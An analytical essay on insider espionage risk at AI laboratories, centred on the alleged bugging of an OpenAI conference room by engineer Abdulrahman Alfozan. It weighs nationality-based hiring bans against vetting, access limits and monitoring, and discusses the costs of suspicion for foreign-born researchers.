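A 35-year-old Saudi citizen with degrees from MIT and Berkeley joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room that he had no authority to enter. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) adds that meetings there often covered the company's research, technical progress, priorities and dealings with governments. Recordings of such meetings would be excellent intelligence on how fast OpenAI is progressing.

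Staff found the device during a routine check, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which summarises Financial Times reporting. On 5 October cameras filmed Alfozan entering the room and apparently looking behind the television. Security staff opened a bag he had left in another room that day and found his identity card and a second recorder, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026). The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

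Prosecutors say that former OpenAI engineer Alfozan had more than 160 hours of recordings on his laptop, covering dozens of meetings in September. OpenAI believes the recorder it found was planted on about 28 September. If both claims are right, he must have used another device earlier or planted the same one more than once. He allegedly also had transcripts made by AI, sorted the recordings by date and renamed them by content. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) adds that his phone held a photograph of confidential terms for a partnership between OpenAI and another company. OpenAI has said it saw no sign that he improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*.

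The prosecutors' filings describe the OpenAI employee's extensive Saudi contacts. A member of the royal family repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI venture in Saudi Arabia, and he replied that he wouldn't leave OpenAI until his stock had vested. He was in touch with the Saudi communications minister, and he asked an internal OpenAI tool about the company's meetings with the minister's department and with Humain, the Saudi state's AI company. After the arrest, a Saudi military official paid for the employee's wife and baby to fly home.

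His lawyers deny that he has special or covert ties to the Saudi government and describe him as an over-curious tinkerer. They say in a filing, reported in ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026), that the family booked one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for his paternity leave more than two weeks before the alleged bugging. They also say that he has been a permanent resident since 2020 and had an interview for US citizenship in November.

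The questions about Saudi meetings are hard to explain as tinkering. But some of his contacts were quite open. The minister attended a round table that Alfozan hosted in San Francisco, and an intelligence service would usually want its agent to be less conspicuous. A job offer is also not a request to spy. The prosecutors themselves wrote in October that he might have wanted to help a foreign government, improve his own business prospects, or both. If he hoped for a senior post in Riyadh, he could have seen a use for the recordings without anyone asking him to make them.

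Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, was less careful when the Justice Department announced the arrest, and spoke of protecting American technology from foreign threats. In November prosecutors conceded that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had spied, worked for a foreign government or taken trade secrets, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. A few days later they said they had found trade-secret material on his computer, but added no charge.

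On 19 October Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held because he might flee. On 24 November Tse agreed to release him on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew, saying there was "no spy story" before the court. The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026) reported the lawyer's confirmation of the release the next day. By then prosecutors were already seeking to revoke it, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reported that a judge would hear the request on 3 December. The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to seek a delay.

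### Engineers who leave for a competitor

In August 2025, xAI filed a civil suit against Xuechen Li, an engineer who had worked on its Grok models. The company alleged that he copied confidential files to a personal device in July, days before he resigned to join OpenAI, and that it discovered this in August when it reviewed its computer logs. It did not allege that any government was involved, and wanted to recover the files and stop OpenAI from using them. A judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI for a competitor.

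In a bigger dispute of this kind, over hardware, Apple says OpenAI took at least 481 trade secrets through job candidates and people it hired from Apple, according to Mekelburg's *Apple alleges OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets, flags hardware chief's role*. Apple says that OpenAI's hardware chief, a former Apple executive, moved tens of thousands of confidential files to his own computer. OpenAI denies the claims and has in turn accused Apple of stealing OpenAI's secrets. It has agreed not to use the disputed material while the case continues.

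A departing engineer is in some ways easier to catch than a spy who plans to stay, because his resignation gives the company a reason to check what he has recently copied.

### When they turned, and how long nobody noticed

| Person | Time from joining to the first known or alleged misuse | Time until the employer noticed | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abouammo | About 1 year | He left before anyone at Twitter caught him | An FBI investigation |
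| Alzabarah (alleged) | Almost 2 years | About 6 months | A reported warning from Western intelligence |
| Ding | About 3 years | About 19 months | New uploads, then news of his pitch |
| Alfozan (alleged) | About 14 months | Less than a month | A routine check of a room |
| Li (alleged) | About 17 months | About 2 weeks | A review of computer logs |

Nobody has shown that any of the five took the job in order to spy. In each case the first known misuse came at least a year after the person joined. The Saudi aide approached the two Twitter employees while they worked there, and Li was moving to a new employer. Alfozan's case is less clear because, if the charge is true, his motive could have come from the offers he received at OpenAI or from something earlier.

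Ding's case shows how hard it can be to tell whether an insider was tempted by an outside offer or acted on his own initiative. Prosecutors dated his first upload to 21 May 2022 and his talks with Rongshu to around June. If those dates are complete, he began copying before anyone offered him a job, and the offer gave him a use for what he had copied. Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) reported that the offer came first, in 2021, and the thefts soon after, but the later court reporting supports the 2022 date.

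None of the known cases involved a planted agent, but such agents may have gone undetected. A well-trained agent would also behave normally for a year or more, and would be less likely than Ding to promote stolen technology to investors. The two quick discoveries do not prove that detection is improving, either. Alfozan had worked at OpenAI for only 15 months when he was arrested, so he could not have gone undetected there for longer. Most staff at the leading laboratories are equally new. If agents there typically went five years before being caught, hardly any would have been caught yet.

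### Whether citizenship or a check at hiring would have helped

In the four cases that have raised the question of a foreign state's involvement, one person was a US citizen (Abouammo), two were permanent residents (Ding and Alfozan) and one was a Saudi citizen with, as far as is known, neither status. Three non-citizens out of four is weak evidence of a pattern. If, for illustration, 40% of the staff in comparable jobs were not citizens, four people drawn at random would include three or more non-citizens about 18% of the time. Investigators also look harder at foreign nationals when they suspect espionage, which would make this result even more likely.

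A court found only one person in these cases to be a foreign agent, and that person was a US citizen. A rule against hiring Chinese nationals, whose employment at AI companies some Trump administration officials have called a security weakness, would have kept out only Ding. The other three cases concern Saudi Arabia.

A background check would probably have missed Ding and Alfozan too. The US government had vetted both before giving them permanent residence, which Ding received only a year before he started copying files. Alfozan had been an intern at Meta, Microsoft and SAP, and Ding had held ordinary jobs in Silicon Valley. Nothing public suggests that either had done anything before being hired that should have worried an employer.

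Their behaviour afterwards was more revealing. Alzabarah opened thousands of accounts that his job gave him no reason to open. Ding had undeclared roles at two other companies, and badge records showed him at the office while he was in China. Alfozan allegedly asked an internal tool about meeting rooms, their capacities and executives' calendars. Aviv Nahum, whose company sells software for spotting such behaviour, told the Wall Street Journal that employers traditionally verify someone's identity and then trust them. These cases support his argument that this approach misses threats that develop later.

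Monitoring has limits. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Axios in 2024 that insiders are hard to catch "short of having a camera that is always watching employees". Google and OpenAI both had cameras, but in each case the footage became useful mainly after somebody had another reason to look at it.

### What the public record leaves out

These are only the cases that somebody discovered and made public. A company that catches an employee copying files can dismiss him quietly, and it may prefer to if a trial would reveal what he took or alarm its investors. An intelligence agency that identifies a foreign agent may leave him in place to learn who he reports to. Such cases may differ from the public ones in how the insider was recruited and how long he lasted. A laboratory therefore can't use these five examples to estimate what share of its insiders are planted, or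 how common any kind of insider is.

Courts can also find less wrongdoing than prosecutors alleged. The first Trump administration's China Initiative included a series of mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin, according to The Wire China. A judge threw out Ding's espionage convictions after seven months, finding too little evidence that he meant to benefit China's government. Two months later, in October 2026, a Wall Street Journal article still said that he had given Google's material to China. A count of AI espionage cases based on headlines would include Ding and probably Alfozan, though neither has a conviction for spying.

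### What laboratories tell their staff

OpenAI was warning its employees about spies before it found the recorder. The Journal article republished by Mint also describes instructions not to wear company logos outside the office and to use privacy screens on laptops on public transport. Some sessions include the story of a US diplomat in Russia. In the story, a foreign intelligence service sent a blonde woman to his hotel room with champagne, then a redhead when he turned her away, and finally a young man.

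Most of this advice prepares employees for an approach by a stranger. The Saudi aide who recruited Abouammo was a business contact with a legitimate reason to meet him, and employees may find it harder to suspect someone like that. The warnings would have been even less useful against Ding, who seems to have needed no persuading. An employee who has decided to steal won't report himself, so a laboratory has to rely on access limits, log reviews and searches of its own meeting rooms.

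## What open hiring gains and what restricting it costs

A laboratory that can't reliably catch spies among its staff might prefer not to hire the people it considers most likely to spy. That usually means turning away people from China, where many of the researchers who built American AI grew up and studied. A strict hiring rule can therefore exclude some of the best candidates, including many who would never have spied.

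### How much American AI depends on foreign researchers

The best-known figure comes from the think tank MacroPolo, which found that 38% of the top AI researchers working in the United States in 2022 had first degrees from China. MacroPolo has since closed, but others have continued its work. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, was published in September 2026 and covers 10,280 authors with papers at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

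| Share of the researchers in the sample | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 46% | 57% |
| Work in China | 27% | 41% |
| Work in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Took their first degree in China and stayed or returned to work there (as a share of all with Chinese first degrees) | 57% | 69% |

China now employs more of these researchers than the United States does. According to Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*, 97% of those working in China took their first degree there, while only 34% of those working in the United States took theirs in America. The United States would therefore lose about two-thirds of its group if it employed only people with American first degrees.

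The Chinese-educated share of researchers in the United States is still large, though estimates differ. InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026) cites Ma as saying that it rose by four percentage points over the latest period. La Nación's *China está ganando la carrera por el talento de la IA*, a translated Economist article, puts it at about 35%, the same as the share with American first degrees. The Economist used a random sample of 600 papers, while Ma and Yang could include only people whose online profiles gave their education and employer.

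Conference authors may also differ from the staff of a frontier laboratory. The Economist notes that Chinese academics often need conference papers to win promotion, while America's best researchers increasingly work at companies that publish little. It found that 15% of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, including marketing and design staff, had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. But half of the first researchers at Meta's superintelligence laboratory were from China, according to a leaked list. A ban on Chinese staff would therefore hurt some teams far more than company-wide figures suggest.

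Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that roughly 70% of the leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Many of them are now citizens or permanent residents, so a ban on foreigners would exclude fewer than 70%.

Training foreign researchers is a better investment for the United States if they stay, and in one study most Chinese AI researchers did. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed up 100 Chinese-educated researchers who had papers at NeurIPS in 2019 while working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. Because the sample is small, the true share who stayed could plausibly be anywhere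 between 79% and 92%.

One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models. Five others became professors at leading Chinese universities. A rival can therefore gain a great deal even when only a small share of people leave.

A Hoover Institution study of 356 researchers credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers found that most of those who had trained in the United States had gone home. But the study covered only people who had worked with a Chinese company, which would leave out nearly everyone who had stayed in America, so it can't show how many Chinese students return. Its more useful finding is that over half of the researchers had never had an affiliation outside China. Closing American universities to Chinese students would not have stopped them from building DeepSeek's models.

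Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, argues that security debates usually overlook how much the United States has gained by attracting such people. The retention figures support him for those who arrived before 2019 but are less reassuring about the next generation, because Sheehan and Zhuang see signs that a growing number of talented Chinese researchers never come.

### Barring people by nationality

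In January 2026 eleven US senators asked the Energy Secretary to ban Chinese citizens from the country's national laboratories. According to NewKerala's *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs* (2026), they argued that vetting isn't enough, because Chinese law obliges citizens to help the intelligence services and the state puts pressure on Chinese people abroad. This is the best argument for a ban, because a background check can show that somebody is honest today but can't show how he will respond if the police later visit his parents.

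However, citizenship is not a very good guide to who can be threatened through their family. A Chinese-born American with parents in Shanghai may be easier to threaten than a Chinese citizen whose whole family lives in California, but a ban on hiring Chinese citizens would exclude only the second person.

The senators were writing about government laboratories, but Trump administration officials have considered restrictions on companies too. Just Security cites reporting that officials had suggested barring foreign employees from frontier models, and that industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order in June 2026. According to NDTV, Jacob Coxon is 90% sure that Chinese spies work at OpenAI and Anthropic, and wants mandatory background checks and possibly hiring rules like those in aerospace.

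A company would have trouble adopting a ban on its own. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, except in some jobs covered by government security programmes. The Immigration Reform and Control Act of 1986 also protects refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents from employers who prefer citizens, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires the preference. A company may generally refuse to sponsor any work visas, but refusing to sponsor only Chinese applicants would risk a discrimination suit.

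Export controls restrict what foreign employees may see. Under the "deemed export" rule, an employer who shows controlled technology to a foreigner in San Francisco is legally exporting it to that person's country. The employer may need a licence, and must keep the employee away from the controlled work until the licence is granted. The government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals to see controlled weapons data. Just Security notes that AI models complicate this because they can generate controlled information on request. An employee who tests whether a model can help design a weapon might receive such information even if the employer had no files containing it.

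But export law treats permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum as "US persons", who need no licence. In August 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that for years it had discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying and had refused to hire them, wrongly claiming that export controls required this. A federal judge in Texas halted the case that November over how the department appoints its administrative judges, and the department dropped it in early 2025, before any court had decided whether SpaceX had broken the law.

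Aerospace-style rules would have admitted Abdulrahman Alfozan, the Saudi engineer accused of bugging OpenAI, because he was a permanent resident. He had been one for about five years when the company hired him. A citizens-only rule would have kept him out, but OpenAI could not lawfully have adopted one unless the government required it. Even that rule would have excluded him only for a while, since he had a citizenship interview in November 2026.

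Sudden restrictions can be disruptive. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from all users and cut off its own foreign staff. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, say that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born, and that such a rule locks most of a laboratory's engineers out of its own best models. They probably overstate the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents.

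An invented example shows what a ban might achieve in the best case. Suppose a company has 600 employees from a country it fears, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a foreign agent, and 2,400 other employees, each with a 1 in 5,000 chance.

| What the company does | Chance of at least one agent |
|---|---|
| Keeps everyone | 66% among all 3,000 staff |
| Excludes the 600 and leaves their jobs empty | 38% among the remaining 2,400 |
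| Excludes the 600 and replaces them with people from the other group | 45% among all 3,000 |
| Keeps everyone, but lets only a tenth of each group reach the model weights | 10% among the 300 with access |

The ban removes 600 people to eliminate an average of 0.6 agents. The chance of an agent among those who remain is 38% if the foreign service gives up when the company stops hiring its nationals, but 54% if it replaces half the lost agents by recruiting from the other 2,400 people. A foreign service can use an American citizen who has the access it wants, as a Saudi aide did when he recruited Ahmad Abouammo at Twitter.

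Limiting access to the weights to 300 people lowers the chance that an agent can reach them to 10%, and nobody has to be dismissed. But the chance that somebody in the company reports on its progress is still 66%. The 10% is also too low if the service finds out who has access and concentrates on those people. If half of all the agents were among the 300, the chance would rise to 42%.

### Vetting people one at a time

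Individual vetting is less crude than a ban, but spies are so rare that most people flagged by even a fairly accurate test will be innocent. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council's review of the lie detector, illustrates this with a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, who take such a test.

| How examiners set the test | Spies who fail | Innocent employees who fail | Spies who pass |
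|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| To accuse few innocent people | 2 | 39 | 8 |

With the stricter setting, an employee who fails has a 1 in 200 chance of being a spy. The gentler setting raises that chance to 1 in 20 but lets most spies pass. If a laboratory with 3,000 staff and three foreign agents used the stricter setting, two or three of the agents would fail, along with about 480 innocent people. If the laboratory had no agents, about the same number would fail, and the results would not show that all of them were innocent.

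The US Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from using lie detectors to screen staff. But the arithmetic applies to any screening method that is sometimes wrong, including questionnaires, credit checks and software that searches for foreign connections.

How much the errors matter depends on what the company does with the results. If it fires the 480, it does more damage than most spies would. If it uses the results to decide whose records to look at next, a wrong result may waste an afternoon's work. A second check with the same accuracy and unrelated errors would reduce the 480 to about 77, though it would also clear some agents. But the errors would often be related, because the same overseas relatives or trips home could make somebody fail both checks.

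Some AI companies were screening staff by 2024, although Coxon said they don't run background checks. Folha de S.Paulo's *Empresas do Vale do Silício reforçam segurança após casos de espionagem chinesa* (2024) reported that Google and OpenAI had stepped up their screening, citing people who worked there. It also reported that the trend had raised fears of xenophobia. Bill Priestap, a former head of FBI counterintelligence, told the paper that ties to certain countries can make people open to exploitation even if they don't want to harm their employer. So vetting has to look for vulnerability, which many honest people have, as well as bad intentions.

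Just Security proposes vetting people more thoroughly the more damage they could do. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government lists. People who use unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities would answer questions about foreign contacts. The few who could move model weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face an investigation like the one for a government clearance, covering foreign influence and financial trouble. Checks on them would continue afterwards.

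Arms-export rules already contain a version of the middle step. One provision requires employers to look for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel, continuing business ties or contact with their officials, and does not disqualify an employee for nationality alone. This is fairer than a ban because it is based on what a person does. It would still affect immigrants most, since they naturally visit and call the countries they come from.

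A review of this kind would have turned up a business tie to ask Alfozan about. Hindustan Times' *Who is Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI employee caught planting a recording device* reported that Raed Ventures, a venture-capital firm in Riyadh, made him a venture partner in 2023. Such a role is ordinary for a well-connected engineer, and no reasonable employer would have rejected him over it. It might have led OpenAI to ask again later about his Saudi business contacts, but only if the company had chosen to review permanent residents, which export rules don't require.

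California law makes it harder to vet job applicants in secret. An employer there that has an outside firm investigate an applicant's character or background must disclose the inquiry, get written permission and let the applicant request the report. These rules protect applicants from errors they would otherwise never hear about. But Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that nobody should show a counterintelligence assessment to the candidate it describes, because a real agent would learn what the investigators knew.

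A presidential memorandum in June 2026 offered a possible way round this by listing personnel vetting as something security agencies could help AI companies with. An agency could keep the sensitive information and send the laboratory only a recommendation. That would protect intelligence sources, but an employee who lost his access because of a mistake in a secret file would find it very hard to get the mistake corrected. The faults in the dossier on Joseph Rotblat came to light only because the intelligence chief at Los Alamos discussed it with him.

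### Limiting what staff can reach

Access limits reduce the harm done when vetting misjudges someone. One such limit is to require two people to approve each use of the weights. In the invented example, 300 people have access, and there is a 10% chance that at least one is a foreign agent but only a 0.5% chance that at least two are. The rule therefore reduces the risk about twentyfold if agents don't recruit each other and every approver checks carefully what they are approving.

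Neither condition is safe to assume. Agents recruit each other, as the Rosenberg network did, and an agent may not need an accomplice if he can give an honest colleague a plausible reason for the request. A person who approves forty requests a day will probably stop reading them. The rule works best when requests are rare, which requires a laboratory to arrange its work so that few people need the weights.

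OpenAI took several steps of this kind. The July 2025 Financial Times report that described the Strawberry "tent" also said that the company had started keeping some of its technology on computers with no outside connection and controlling entry to certain rooms with fingerprint scans. Its systems blocked internet connections unless somebody had approved them. According to the report, the company had tightened its security after DeepSeek released its R1 model that January.

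These measures left much of OpenAI's research open to its own staff. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, anyone at OpenAI with access to its code could see the technical details of many projects. Five people familiar with the matter said staff had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and some concluded that managers cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. In August 2026, a senior executive reportedly moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work.

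A company has good reason to leave its code open to its researchers, who can then borrow solutions, notice mistakes and find out whether another team has already tried an idea. The algorithmic secrets that a laboratory most wants to compartmentalise are also the ones its researchers can most easily use. Restricting them may therefore slow research more than restricting the weights, which few people need to copy.

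RAND's higher security levels combine access limits with measures aimed at staff. Just Security reports that the SL5 Task Force, a group working on RAND's highest level, likewise proposes graduated vetting, monitoring and access controls. It also suggests that laboratories log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, because an ordinary file log won't show that someone used a model to produce sensitive material.

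Monitoring software, like the polygraph, flags innocent people. If it wrongly flags 1 employee in 1,000 each working day, a company of 3,000 gets three false alarms a day, or about 750 a year. But a false alarm in monitoring does less harm than one in hiring, because an investigator can often settle it by asking the employee's manager why the employee needed the file. Monitoring can also catch people who become disloyal after they are hired, as the insiders in the known cases seem to have done.

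Companies worry most that restrictions will slow them down. Mehta notes that the stricter measures Brianna Rosen called for in December 2026 could slow model development. Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" in such intense competition.

A rough calculation suggests when restrictions are worth the slower research. Suppose a company leads its rival by six months and faces a 30% chance each year of a theft that wipes out the lead. It loses an average of 1.8 months of its lead to theft each year. Access limits that halved the chance of theft would save 0.9 months a year, so they would be worthwhile if they slowed research by less than 7.5%, or 0.9 months a year. A ban that removed a fifth of the staff and slowed research by a fifth would lose the company 2.4 months a year, more than the 1.8 months it would save even if the ban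 stopped every theft.

All these figures are invented, and a company that replaced the excluded staff would slow down less. The calculation also includes only the effect on the lead. A government that feared what a rival might do with a stolen model would give more weight to preventing theft and accept a larger delay.

### What suspicion costs

The US Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022, provides the best recent evidence of how researchers respond to suspicion. It was meant to counter economic espionage, but many of its cases against academics concerned undisclosed Chinese funding or positions. MIT Technology Review counted 148 defendants by December 2021. Nearly 90% were of Chinese heritage, and courts had convicted about a quarter of the defendants.

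*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie et al., 2023) reports a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, conducted in the last months of the China Initiative. Of those surveyed, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country, though 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology. Xie and colleagues also found in publication records that departures of China-born scientists rose by 75% after the initiative began, and that about two-thirds of those who left went to China.

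The programme can't account for all of this. The pandemic began during the same period, China was offering scientists better jobs, and people who felt aggrieved may have been more likely to answer the survey. But fear can do harm without making people leave. Of the surveyed scientists who had won federal grants, 45% said they now avoided applying for them.

AI researchers seem to have been harder to drive away, since 87 of Sheehan and Zhuang's 100 stayed throughout the period. Those 87 already had jobs in a field that pays very well in America. Students deciding where to go have less to lose by choosing another country, and they may also have American offers withdrawn. The Economist reports that Purdue University did this to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to Chinese institutions. At some American AI meetings, Chinese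 researchers feel they have to explain that they aren't corporate spies.

Qian Xuesen's case is the classic example of what a country can lose by driving out a foreign scientist. He came to the United States from China in 1935, advised the American military on rockets during the war and helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 the government accused him of having been a communist, withdrew his security clearance and detained him when he tried to travel to China. It kept him under restrictions until 1955, when it let him leave in an exchange for Americans held in China. Dan Kimball, who had been the Navy's under secretary, called his treatment "the stupidest thing this country ever did". Qian went on to lead the development of China's missiles.

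The common claim that America gave China its missile programme is overstated, because Soviet engineers and missiles also helped at the start, and Qian had already been preparing to go back, perhaps only for a visit, when officials stopped him. Still, nobody ever proved that he had spied, and by the time he left he had good reason to want to help his home country. The Federation of American Scientists makes a similar point about research grants, arguing that a scientist whom the government turns down on security grounds still has the idea and now has a reason to look for money elsewhere.

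Companies can lose people through their public statements as well as their hiring policies. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese physicist, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025. He attributed about 40% of his decision to disagreement with Anthropic's statements about China. The company had described China as an adversarial nation when it banned Chinese-controlled firms from using its models. The United States did not lose a researcher, since Yao moved to another American employer.

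Ordinary immigration problems can drive researchers away, as suspicion can. The San Francisco Standard's *"One of the best AI researchers" was denied a Green Card* (2025) described the case of Kai Chen, a Canadian who had worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and lived in the United States for 12 years. After the government refused her permanent residence, she left for Vancouver, planning to work remotely. OpenAI said there might have been a problem with the paperwork, and nobody suggested that she was a security risk.

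### China's limits on its own researchers

China controls its AI staff more tightly than the United States does, mostly by making it harder for them to leave the country. By early 2025, its authorities were advising leading researchers against travel to the United States. That March, the technology news site The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had had to hand in their passports. InfoCom reports that China has since adopted rules under which citizens who break its export controls can be barred from leaving the country for months or years if their actions threaten the security of its industry or technology.

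Travel limits protect secrets because a researcher who stays in China can't talk to a foreign competitor at a conference, take a job in California or meet an American intelligence officer in a hotel. The limits are less useful against someone who communicates secretly from home, and they may deepen an employee's discontent.

They could also discourage people from coming back to China. A Chinese researcher in California who is thinking of joining a laboratory in Beijing must consider that he may be unable to return to America if the job goes badly. So far this hasn't stopped China from keeping more of its talent. Ma and Yang attribute the improvement mainly to better opportunities at home and to American barriers to entry, and Ma says that pay has come fairly close to Silicon Valley's. If so, American restrictions on Chinese researchers have helped China recruit them.

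### How strict to be, and with whom

The case for much stricter security rests on the size of the possible loss. War on the Rocks (2025) calls the leading laboratories "the security equivalent of swiss cheese" and warns that China could gain military and economic superiority through AI, partly by espionage. If that is even moderately likely, a laboratory should accept some delay to protect its weights. A company will be reluctant to accept that delay if its American rivals don't, which is a good reason for the government to impose the same rules on all of them. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said in December 2026 that the laboratories should "be required to do a lot more".

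Rules can be strict without being based on nationality. In November 2026, a month after Alfozan's arrest, Damien Ma argued in the Washington Post for repealing the order from Trump's first term that restricts Chinese graduate students. According to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), he argued this because American progress at the frontier depends heavily on talent from China. A government could follow both Neuberger's advice and Ma's.

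It is harder to decide whether a laboratory should scrutinise all its employees equally. Investigators have limited time, and they might reasonably spend it where they expect to find the most agents. Suppose the company in the earlier example has time for 300 thorough investigations. It could investigate 300 people chosen at random from the 600 it considers riskier, or the 300 people from both groups who have access to the weights.

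| Whom the company investigates | Agents expected among them | Of those, agents who can reach the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 300 people from the riskier group | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| All 300 people with access to the weights | 0.108 | 0.108 |

Choosing whom to investigate by nationality would cover nearly three times as many agents as choosing by access, but less than a third as many who could steal the model. Investigating everyone with access, whatever their nationality, therefore protects the weights better, even if the company is right that one group is five times as risky. A foreign service would also soon notice if the company investigated only one nationality, and could recruit people of another.

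The case for investigating the riskier group more closely is stronger for secrets that most of the staff know, such as the date of the next training run, because access no longer helps a laboratory decide whom to investigate. But investigating 300 people from that group would still miss most of the agents in the company, and at least 299 of the 300 would be innocent. The laboratory would probably gain more by telling fewer people these secrets.
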